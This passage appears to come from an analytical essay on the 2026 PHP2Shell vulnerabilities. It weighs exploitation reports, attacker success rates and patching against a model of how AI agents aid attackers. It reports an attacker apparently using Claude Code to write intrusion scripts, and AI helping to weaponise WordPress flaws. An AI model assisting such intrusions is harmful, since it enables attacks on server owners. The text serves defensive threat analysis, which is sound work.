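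By 26 October nobody had reported the mass attacks many people had feared. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr gave "a firm 'No'" to the question of whether reliable, indiscriminate exploitation was happening. Unit 42 withdrew its statement that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency, since it could not confirm how they had got in. On the same day the US agency CISA confirmed that some attackers had exploited the flaws, but *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) describes the extent as unclear.

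One serious attack had already taken place. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes activity that the Israeli security company Dream observed on 25 October. An attacker had taken complete control of 25 servers in the USA, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three of them were in an environment affiliated with the US government, where the attacker had then reached the system that manages accounts and passwords. The lack of public reports on 26 October was therefore weak evidence that no attack had happened.

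The attacker was not a beginner. Dream suspects a link to China and found that the exploit was a private version, first developed in a laboratory and tailored to one company's firewalls. AI seems to have helped, since the attacker had installed Claude Code and the style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that a model had written parts of them. The campaign started from about 19,000 exposed firewalls, of which about 5,000 revealed their software version. The attacker narrowed these to 240 suitable targets and took over 25. That is 10% of the suitable targets but 0.13% of the exposed firewalls, and anyone who uses the model has to decide which success rate to use.

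The episode fits the model well, because the success rate decided the outcome. There were a great many attempts, and many servers were weak because they ran outdated versions of PHP. But CrowdSec found that no public exploit worked reliably on a default set-up, so the attempts achieved almost nothing. If agents could already give any beginner a reliable exploit for a difficult new flaw, some of the people behind the 1,187 addresses should have had one within five days, and attacks on ordinary servers would have followed. The security company Trail of Bits did develop an exploit that its chief executive called "production-grade", but it kept the code private.

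Early protection may partly explain the outcome. CrowdSec had a filter in place nearly four hours before PHP released its fix, and many organisations updated quickly. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. This is hard to establish, because people installed the updates in response to the alarm, and those updates then made the alarm look excessive.

A case from July suggests that the main reason is how hard the flaws are to exploit. Attackers exploited two vulnerabilities in WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, on a large scale, even though fixes were available. *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into an attack. Earlier that month, an exposed server had shown how attackers automatically used known flaws to plant hidden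 access in thousands of WordPress sites (Underhill, 2026, *WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed*). Owners of WordPress sites and owners of PHP servers are both often slow to update, so the difference is probably that the WordPress attacks worked on almost any site with the flaw, which let people copy them.

This could still change for the PHP flaws. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that on 23 November researchers disclosed a related vulnerability that reopens the same route into a server. If somebody publishes an exploit that works reliably on ordinary servers, beginners will be able to run it, just as earlier beginners ran other people's exploits. An agent would help them most after the break-in, by deciding what to do inside each server.
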